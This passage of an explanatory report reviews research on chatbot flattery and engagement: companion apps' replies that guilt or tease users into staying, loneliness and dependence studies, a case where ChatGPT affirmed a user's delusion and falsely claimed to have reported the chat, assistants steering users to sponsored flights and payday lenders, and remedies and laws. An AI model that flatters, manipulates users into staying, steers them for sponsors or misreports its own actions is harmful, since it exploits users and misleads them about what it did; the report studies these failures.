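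The claim that human contact feels "more effortful" is based on a different experiment. After one conversation with a flattering or neutral assistant, 592 people predicted how hard it would be to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem. Those who had talked to the flattering assistant expected slightly more effort (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through (0.26 SD). The researchers studied only a single session and did not follow participants into the real conversation, so the results cannot show whether it took more effort or whether the expectation grows over time.

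Over the three weeks, flattery had no detectable effect on people's emotional well-being or intellectual humility. It also didn't lead them to rate themselves more favourably against the average person, although it had in Rathje and colleagues' shorter conversations. The finding on social satisfaction came from an exploratory measure, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

In a separate test, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. This makes it harder to call their choice a mistake, because the flattering version may suit someone who wants comfort after a bad day, though it would serve them badly if they were deciding whether to leave their job.

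### When the user says goodbye

Some users of companion apps say goodbye before they leave, which gives the chatbot a last chance to keep them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 12 to 23% of conversations in three collections of chats. They then tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user for four exchanges and then said goodbye. They looked for replies that tried to keep the user, for example through guilt, curiosity or pressure.

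PolyBuzz gave such replies to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, never gave one. If these rates also held for real users, and users said goodbye as often as in the three collections, about 4 to 9% of all conversations on the five apps would include one of these replies.

Flourish is a wellness app that belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras, so the contrast fits the idea that commercial incentives produce such replies. Chai fits it less well, because the company has published its experiments on making conversations longer, yet its app had the lowest rate of the five. Several of these apps also offer many fictional characters, so a reply in which the character grabs the user's arm could be role-play that a model picked up from fiction rather than a tactic that anyone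 at the company chose.

To measure the effect on real people, the researchers built a companion and had 1,161 participants chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then said goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could either leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
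| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaining that it is too soon to leave | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

People who saw the hint stayed six times as long as those who got the neutral farewell, mainly because they were curious. Some of the extra messages came from people who were angry and wrote back to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effects. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three quarters of them the user had repeated that they were leaving. Many users were simply being polite. One, whose companion had described grabbing their arm, offered to talk again after eight in the evening.

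Guilt may have failed because participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year might find it harder to ignore a plea to stay. The researchers found that the hint worked no better after 15 minutes of conversation than after five, but both are short periods.

Participants had been told to say goodbye when their time was up, so some may have been happy to go on, and the result does not necessarily show that these replies overrode a decision to leave. The extra minute or so is trivial by itself, but a company might still care about it because small delays across millions of conversations add up to a lot of use.

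Fear for its reputation might not stop a company from using the hint, the most effective tactic. De Freitas and colleagues showed each of 1,137 people one of the exchanges and asked how likely they would be to abandon the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 74 for the companion that grabbed the user's arm, 70 for the one that pleaded, 43 for the one that used the hint and 46 for a neutral reply. Participants considered the hint more manipulative than the neutral reply, but it didn't make them more likely to say they would abandon the app.

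### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to measure harm more directly. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and also to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

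The most striking result was that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. But this comparison was not randomised, because participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum. Something else, such as a break-up in the second week, could have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT.

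The features the researchers assigned made little difference. For the same amount of use, people who used either voice were slightly less dependent than people who used text, and slightly less lonely, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale. Personal topics made people a little lonelier than a free choice of topic did (by 0.03 points), but less dependent.

Random assignment doesn't fully protect even these comparisons from bias, because they adjust for time spent, which the voice itself affected. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people using text. Suppose the voice directly reduces loneliness by 0.04 points, but the extra time it encourages increases loneliness by the same amount. The adjusted figure would show a benefit of 0.04, although people given the voice were no better off. An evaluation of a design that keeps people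 talking therefore has to include the effects of the extra talking.

The trial therefore doesn't support the simple view that a more engaging assistant makes people worse off, but it doesn't rule it out. It had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly overall, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study. People who had a bad experience may have been among those who left.

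Phang and colleagues also ran software over more than three million ordinary ChatGPT conversations to look for signs of emotional use, such as affection or a search for support. They focused on about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users rarely or never showed any given sign, but the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, emotional use stayed level or declined for most users but rose in a small group.

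An average across all users would hide this group, as the average rating in the simulated therapy sessions hid the harm to a few gameable users. The analysis can't show whether ChatGPT caused the rise, because OpenAI did not know what else was happening in these people's lives.

### Do companions make people lonely, or do lonely people choose them?

With companion apps, it is even harder to tell cause from effect, because loneliness is a reason to download one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues studied Character.AI users in *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). An earlier version, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), describes a survey of 1,131 users and some 400,000 messages donated by 244 people. People with small social networks were more likely to use the app for companionship, and this use was associated with lower well-being, especially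 among people who disclosed a lot about themselves.

In human relationships, opening up usually goes with feeling better. According to Stanford University (2026), Zhang and Zhao suspect that disclosure to a chatbot is different because the chatbot has no life of its own to share in return and may respond badly to emotional messages. They may be right, but people also disclose more when they have more troubles. Somebody going through a divorce will probably tell a chatbot more, and feel worse, than somebody who talks to it about football.

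An invented example shows how far such comparisons can be distorted just by who chooses to use an app. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely and rate their well-being at 4 out of 10, and the other 800 rate theirs at 7. Half of the lonely people and 5% of the others use a companion app, which raises each user's well-being by half a point.

| | Lonely people | Other people | Average well-being |
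|---|---|---|---|
| Use the app | 100, at 4.5 | 40, at 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Do not use it | 100, at 4.0 | 760, at 7.0 | 6.7 |

Users are 1.3 points worse off than non-users, although the app helped every user. Researchers can adjust for loneliness if they measure it well, but not for events they never asked about, such as a divorce. A survey therefore can't establish the causal claim in Stanford HAI's headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), even with the word "may".

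Surveying the same people twice helps somewhat to separate cause from effect. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), neither how intensely people used chatbots nor how much they disclosed to them at the first survey directly predicted their well-being at the second, after adjusting for their earlier well-being. People who disclosed more to chatbots spent less time with others in person, and the paper treats this lost contact as how companionship reduces well-being. But disclosure and time with others were measured in the same survey, so people may have confided in a chatbot because they already had fewer people to see.

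### A case of delusion

Trials with a thousand people are too small to reveal much about rare and severe harm, so researchers must rely partly on individual cases. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined one in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). Over three weeks in May 2025, a Canadian named Allan Brooks became convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break internet encryption. Brooks gave Adler the full transcript of about a million words.

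Adler ran some of the detection software that OpenAI and MIT had published for their study on a sample of 200 messages. It classified more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was special. When Brooks began to suspect that something was wrong, ChatGPT claimed to have reported the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do.

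This case report is valuable because it documents what the chatbot wrote, including its encouragement of a false belief over many days, which a test of single replies would miss. It can't show how often this happens, or whether Brooks would have developed some other fixed idea without ChatGPT, though the transcript suggests that the encouragement probably played some part. The 85% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same software detects unwavering agreement in conversations that end well.

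### Relief for people with few alternatives

Companions can also make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* cites research in which a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. Some of the evidence comes from earlier work led by De Freitas, who also led the study of goodbyes. In that earlier work, feeling heard explained much of the relief. The same product could comfort people during a conversation and also make the conversation harder to end.

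For some people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no support at all. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a six-month study, followed 18 Americans who already used general assistants for emotional support. One could not afford therapy even at a reduced price. Others didn't want to burden their friends, or had moved and lost their therapist and social circle. Most had started with tasks such as schoolwork or planning and drifted into personal matters without noticing.

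The current chatbot users studied by Vecchione and colleagues valued having somewhere to turn at any hour without being judged. They also described dependence and one-sided validation, and many carried on despite knowing the risks, which the researchers call a constrained choice. The sample can't show how common this is, and it left out people who had tried a chatbot once and given up. But the finding does mean that a chatbot could be worse for someone than a good friend and still better than the support they have.

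The same app may also affect people in opposite ways. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, concludes that identical systems intensify whatever emotional state a user brings to them. If that is true more widely, an average effect near zero could hide benefits to some users and harm to others.

### Is it addiction?

None of the studies above establishes that heavy chatbot use is an addiction, though some users describe it as one. A raised score on a questionnaire is much weaker evidence than a diagnosis. After the first week of the OpenAI and MIT trial, the average score for problematic use was 1.20, where 1 is the lowest possible. For comparison, the World Health Organization defines gaming disorder as losing control over gaming, putting it before other activities and continuing despite harm, normally for at least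 a year. A four-week trial is too short to diagnose anyone by that standard.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did find an early sign of something similar in an experiment. They used steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity, to vary how strongly an assistant sought a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking version might joke, claim experiences of its own or gradually confide in the user. They randomly assigned people to different settings. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but became more attached to them and more interested in having an AI companion in future.

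Addiction researchers consider this separation between liking something and wanting it a warning sign. People can want something they enjoy less than they used to without losing control over it, so the separation alone doesn't amount to addiction, but it is a reason not to treat continued use as proof of benefit. Users can also be harmed without being addicted, for example by bad advice about a marriage in a single conversation.

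### Why users think chatbots flatter them

Many users have noticed the flattery and have theories about it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Some users interpreted closing offers such as "Would you like me to..." as people-pleasing designed to maximise engagement. Another user thought the system was optimised to agree rather than to be accurate, and another thought language models only reproduce patterns from their training data.

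Each of these theories has some support. OpenAI's account of its withdrawn GPT-4o update fits the idea that training rewarded agreement, and Yang and colleagues' tests of open models fit the idea that models copy their training examples. The theory about engagement has the least direct evidence in ChatGPT's case. A closing offer may keep people talking, but it could also have passed OpenAI's tests because it is often useful, and users can't tell from the offer itself which explanation is right.

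Some users checked for flattery by submitting deliberately bad business ideas, asking a rival assistant or pretending to be somebody else, which is close to the method that Li and colleagues used. Noshin and colleagues found these users' posts by searching for words related to flattery, so they mostly heard from people who had noticed it. Their findings therefore need not contradict those of Rathje and colleagues, whose participants considered a flattering chatbot unbiased.

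Some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation deliberately sought affirming replies and found them helpful. Others thought that people in these situations were most at risk of becoming dependent. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction, by a rough count based on word lists. One user with health anxiety said that ChatGPT gave them illness statistics on request, which made the anxiety worse, and then offered more.

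## Tests of remedies

Some users notice that a chatbot flatters them, and the easiest remedy is to tell everyone else. This helps if flattery harms people because they don't recognise it. If flattery also works on people who know about it, telling them will do little and someone has to change the product.

### Warning labels

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Most participants saw a banner above the chat throughout. One banner stated only that the chatbot was AI and not human. Another added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third also warned that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. The table compares each banner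 group with people who saw no banner, in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

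The explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less, but any of the differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. A small benefit is still possible, because the margins of error for the explicit warnings reach 0.19 and 0.20 SD for belief in being right, and the researchers had set 0.15 SD as the smallest effect worth detecting. They also didn't include a candid chatbot for comparison, so they can't say what share of flattery's influence a warning might remove.

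People who read the warnings felt just as understood and validated as people who did not, which may be why the advice still influenced them. They may also have thought the warnings applied to other people. The "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment also made little difference to what people chose.

Because the label made people slightly less willing to return, it could also give companies a commercial reason to reduce flattery, if only chatbots that failed a test for it had to carry the warning. Labelling every chatbot would remove that incentive.

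### Asking for a table

Users can do more about sponsored steering, at least when they know what they want. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight experiment on ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. It then added one of four sentences to the user's request.

| Added to the request | Sponsored flight recommended, open models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
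| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last version worked on every model, though one still recommended the sponsored flight 8% of the time. By comparison, when the operator instructed GPT-4o to serve only the customer, its rate fell from 45% to 26%.

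The table probably contributed less than the paper's title suggests. The most effective sentence also tells the assistant to choose by price, and that instruction achieved most of the reduction without a table. A traveller who gives it has already made the decision and only needs the assistant to look up the answer. This works for two similar flights, but someone who wants advice on a pension often doesn't know which criterion to give. The remedy also assumes that the assistant has an accurate list of options. If the operator's software leaves out the cheaper flight, a neutral table will too.

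The researchers tested these sentences only on flights. When a user in financial trouble asked for help, the two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers doubt that comparison shopping would protect such a user and think only safety training could.

Their repetition also shows that such measurements can vary widely with the AI judge used. Judges reading the same replies found that the open models recommended the sponsored flight 47%, 65% or 71% of the time. With the table request, every judge put the figure below 2%. The evidence that the request works is therefore stronger than the evidence on how common the problem was without it.

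### Ranking feeds by other signals

Users can't change what a feed's ranking formula rewards, so the platform has to. One option is to survey users about posts. Companies can't ask every user about every post, so they train a model on the answers to predict the rest. YouTube said in 2021 that it asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watch time", and predicts ratings for everyone else. It did not publish how much weight these predictions get relative to ordinary watch time.

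The New York Times reported in November 2020 that Facebook had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and trained a model to predict which posts they would call bad. Demoting those posts reduced objectionable content, but people opened Facebook less often. The company then tested a weaker version that left more of these posts in the feed. This version did not reduce visits, and Facebook adopted it.

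Other platforms may face a smaller trade-off. Tom Cunningham and colleagues (2024) collected public evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after a workshop with people from industry and universities. They concluded that ranking by engagement keeps users, but that adding surveys or signs of quality, such as a source's reputation, can keep even more of them. Companies are more likely to publish experiments with this result, so the evidence may be too favourable.

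Another option is to reward approval from people who usually disagree. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one post, while 55% and 45% approve of another. With equal numbers of each, both posts average 50%. A rule that scores each post by its lower figure puts the second far ahead, 45 to 10. X uses a more refined version for Community Notes, the corrections that users write under misleading posts. Its software fits this formula to users' ratings:

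rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The last term accounts for approval that comes from shared politics, so a note scores well on helpfulness only if people like it more than their viewpoints would predict. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that once a note appeared on a post, it reduced later reposts by about 46%. The best test of the idea in feeds is by Stray and colleagues, in which such a ranking was among five that slightly reduced polarisation. A weakness of this kind of ranking is that it gives a low score to an accurate post that one side dislikes.

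### Training assistants to push back

Assistants need a different training signal, because a question about a quarrel has no checkable answer and users prefer replies that take their side. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) get one by having the model imagine the other people involved. In one example, an overworked researcher asks whether to have AI write their peer reviews. The model lists ten people with a stake in the decision and keeps three, including the researchers who wrote the papers under review. It then drafts ten replies, some from other people's points of view. A frozen copy of the model classifies each reply as endorsing the user or pushing back, then judges whether each person, including the user, could accept that stance. Training makes replies that everyone could accept more probable than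 replies that anyone would reject.

Training small models from four families with the method cut their endorsement of stated plans to do harm from 34.4% to 3.4%. When the Reddit forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, endorsement fell from 75.0% to 34.1%. When each side of the same quarrel asked in turn, the models told both that they were not at fault 26.6% of the time, down from 62.9%.

The first figure leaves out replies that took no explicit side. For one of the models, only 16% of the original replies to harmful plans took a side, compared with 86% after training. If the rates above hold for that model, explicit endorsements fell only from about 5% to 3% of all replies, while explicit criticism rose from about 10% to 83%. The training mainly taught the model to object where it used to take no side. This is still useful because Cheng and colleagues had found that people often take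 a neutral reply as approval.

Training a model to be neutral did not have the same effect as training it to push back. When told that a user had cheated on a girlfriend, the neutral model replied that the user's feelings were valid, while the model trained to push back called the cheating a betrayal of trust. The model trained to push back also more often blamed users whom the forum had judged not at fault, so some people would get undeserved criticism. The researchers tested only the replies, and nobody has yet shown that people who receive this pushback are more willing to make amends.

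### Scoring an assistant's behaviour

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned concerns about attachment and engagement into a test. Their design code forbids an assistant to claim to have a human life, flatter, offer itself as a replacement for other people, or use "engagement hooks" (tactics that prolong a conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for). They gave 26 models 969 opening messages, taken or rewritten from real ChatGPT conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge the replies on 3,147 checks.

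Grok 4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%. Grok 3, released 19 months before Grok 4.7, failed 67.3%. The researchers kept only checks that at least one of three older models had failed, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made no difference. Across all the models, one of the most common failures was not disclosing that they were AI when a user seemed to treat them as a person.

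Huang and colleagues published the opening messages in May 2026 and the two best models came out in September, so their developers could have trained them on those messages. The researchers therefore also used 229 longer conversations that they have kept private. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again did best, failing 20.1% and 24.0% of the checks, so they probably had not just memorised the answers. But two older Claude models fell from fifth and sixth place to eleventh and fourteenth, so a good first reply does not reliably predict a good fifth reply.

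The private conversations can't show whether a model has learned to satisfy the design code without helping anyone, because they come from the same collection and have the same judge. An assistant that answered lonely people curtly, for example, might pass most of the checks. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a violation marks behaviour linked to risk, not proven harm.

### Can a well-being score be gamed?

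One way around this problem is to measure how people fare. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every provider should offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being. They describe signals that take different amounts of effort to obtain. The easiest is to score single replies for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's perspective. A harder one is to use a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The hardest is to follow up with people and favour conversations that led to less regret.

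Any of these tests can be gamed, even unintentionally. Scoring single replies rewards advice that looks good, even if it isn't. Follow-up surveys miss people who have left. Suppose one version of an assistant benefits 60% of users, and 30% of users answer the survey whether or not they benefited. Its score, the share of respondents who benefited, is 60%. Another version benefits only 55% of users. Of those, 30% answer, but the rest are so annoyed that only 15% of them do. Its score is (0.55 × 0.30) / (0.55 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.15), or 71%, so the company keeps the worse version.

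An assistant could also lower people's regret, either by giving better advice or by flattering them into believing their decisions were right. Scoring the outcome against goals that people stated beforehand would help, for the same reason that penalising preference shifts helped in simulation. It would also help to count everyone who started, including those who left, and to ask friends or partners as well as users. The most important protection is probably to keep some measures out of training, so that they can still show when the training score no longer represents what it was meant to.

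Anderson and colleagues concede that follow-ups are noisy and could turn into surveillance, and want them to be voluntary and minimal. They reply that the current alternative is optimising for approval and retention, which also shapes people's lives and which nobody audits. This is a good reason to measure well-being, but a weaker reason to train on it before anyone knows how reliable the measures are.

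### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The company writes there that Claude should not flatter people or actively optimise for engagement or reliance. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. It accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection, so Claude need not teach coding to someone who just wants working code. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while caring that the person has other sources of support.

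In its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its assistants not to be sycophantic, not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own, and to support users' ties to other people. In the advertising principles it published in January 2026, OpenAI also stated that the company itself does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. That statement does not cover return visits. In August 2025, OpenAI had said that it looks at whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Chai's experiments showed that longer conversations and return visits don't always go together, so a company can stop pursuing one and still pursue the other.

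Outsiders can check how the models behave, for example by saying goodbye to each assistant a few hundred times, or by asking long-term users whether they approve of how much they rely on it. EUDAIMONIA's code forbids some things that Anthropic's constitution allows, such as expressing emotion, so it is an imperfect test of Anthropic's promises. The failure rate for engagement hooks alone would be a fairer comparison.

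Neither document lets outsiders check how a company chooses between finished models. Even if every version followed its constitution in every conversation, the company could still release whichever one brought the most people back. To verify OpenAI's promise, an auditor would need a list of the measures used in its A/B tests and examples of launches it stopped even though use had risen. As a modest first step, Anderson and colleagues ask providers to state what each mode is optimised for.

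### What the law requires

Legislators have written several rules that bear on hidden incentives, and they differ in how much an enforcer has to prove.

| Rule | Status | Whom it covers | What an enforcer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Applies since February 2025 | Providers and users of AI systems in the EU, in any industry | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique that impairs informed choice, changes a decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm |
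| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Applies to all covered platforms since February 2024 | Online platforms, except small firms | An interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs free and informed decisions |
| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposed in November 2026 | Any business with an online interface for consumers | An interface likely to deceive, manipulate or materially distort economic behaviour, or a design on a blacklist |
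| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | A missing notice or safeguard. Private plaintiffs must also show injury |

The AI Act's ban applies broadly but prohibits little in practice, partly because it requires significant harm. The e-book assistant steered many shoppers, but ending up with a different novel is not significant harm, though ending up with a payday loan might be. Under the Act's recitals, a company need not have intended the harm, but "purposefully manipulative" is still a poor description of an assistant that learned to flatter from users' ratings. Outside such bans, the Act imposes minimal obligations on most consumer chatbots, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) points out.

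Article 25 of the Digital Services Act requires no proof of harm, but it leaves out practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. It also applies only to online platforms, which probably excludes a private chat with an assistant. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it considered X's paid blue tick deceptive. It is easier to prove that a tick misleads people about who is verified than that a feed is hard to leave.

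The European Commission announced the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that Article 10 borrows the wording of Article 25 and extends it to every trader. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover and could itself add designs to the blacklist. The Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

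Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Under that definition, a regulator could object to a feed design that keeps people scrolling even if they buy nothing. The regulator would still have to show that the design was likely to distort the decision to keep using the service, and the experiments on social media have not isolated the effect of autoplay or endless scroll.

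The proposal also deals with "addictive design". *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that the term had never appeared in the operative provisions of any EU legislative text before this proposal and another recent one, the KIDS Act. Platforms would have to let people turn addictive features off, according to *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026). A leaked draft also covered AI systems that use simulated relationships to prolong interaction, according to *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (Eastmoney, 2026).

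There is some evidence that off switches work. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people who were offered time limits set them and used the apps less, but they had help with the settings, and a platform has no reason to give that help. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. Making "off" the default would answer much of that objection.

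California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a protocol for suicidal users. They must also remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. Legislators removed a requirement in an earlier version of the bill that operators take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. The final law addresses important dangers, but its notice resembles the banner that had no detectable effect in the labelling study, and it doesn't restrict what operators may optimise for.

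### Speech, paternalism and cost

In the United States, such rules must comply with the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of its feed as protected expression, but did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond solely to how users act online. Ranking by predicted engagement comes close to that description, so governments may have more room to regulate it than a platform's editorial standards. A rule that demoted angry posts would be harder to defend than one that limited autoplay, much as the plaintiff's lawyers in Los Angeles did better to challenge design than content. Compulsory warnings also raise First Amendment problems. Courts most readily accept labels that state plain facts, such as "This chatbot is AI", but only explicit warnings changed how people saw the chatbot.

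The think tank ITIF (2026) argues that EU officials are meddling with platform design without evidence. It points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and that defining addictive features by "excessive" use could cover books and television. ITIF is right that nobody has shown clinically that particular features cause addiction, but a regulator need not show addiction to justify an off switch. People in the phone experiment were willing to pay for limits on their own use, which is evidence that they wanted an off switch. Banning a feature that many people enjoy would be more paternalistic, because it would override their choice, and would need much stronger evidence.

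The Commission's impact assessment, which Domínguez de Olazábal cites, estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each person in the EU, and the estimate depends on the value assigned to an hour of scrolling. Companies would have to redesign their interfaces within a year, and ITIF expects uncertainty and inconsistent enforcement. Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing law already covers these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Their argument has some merit for deceptive interfaces on large platforms, but it is weaker for an AI assistant that steers people in a private conversation, because Article 25 probably doesn't apply there and the AI Act's ban requires significant harm.
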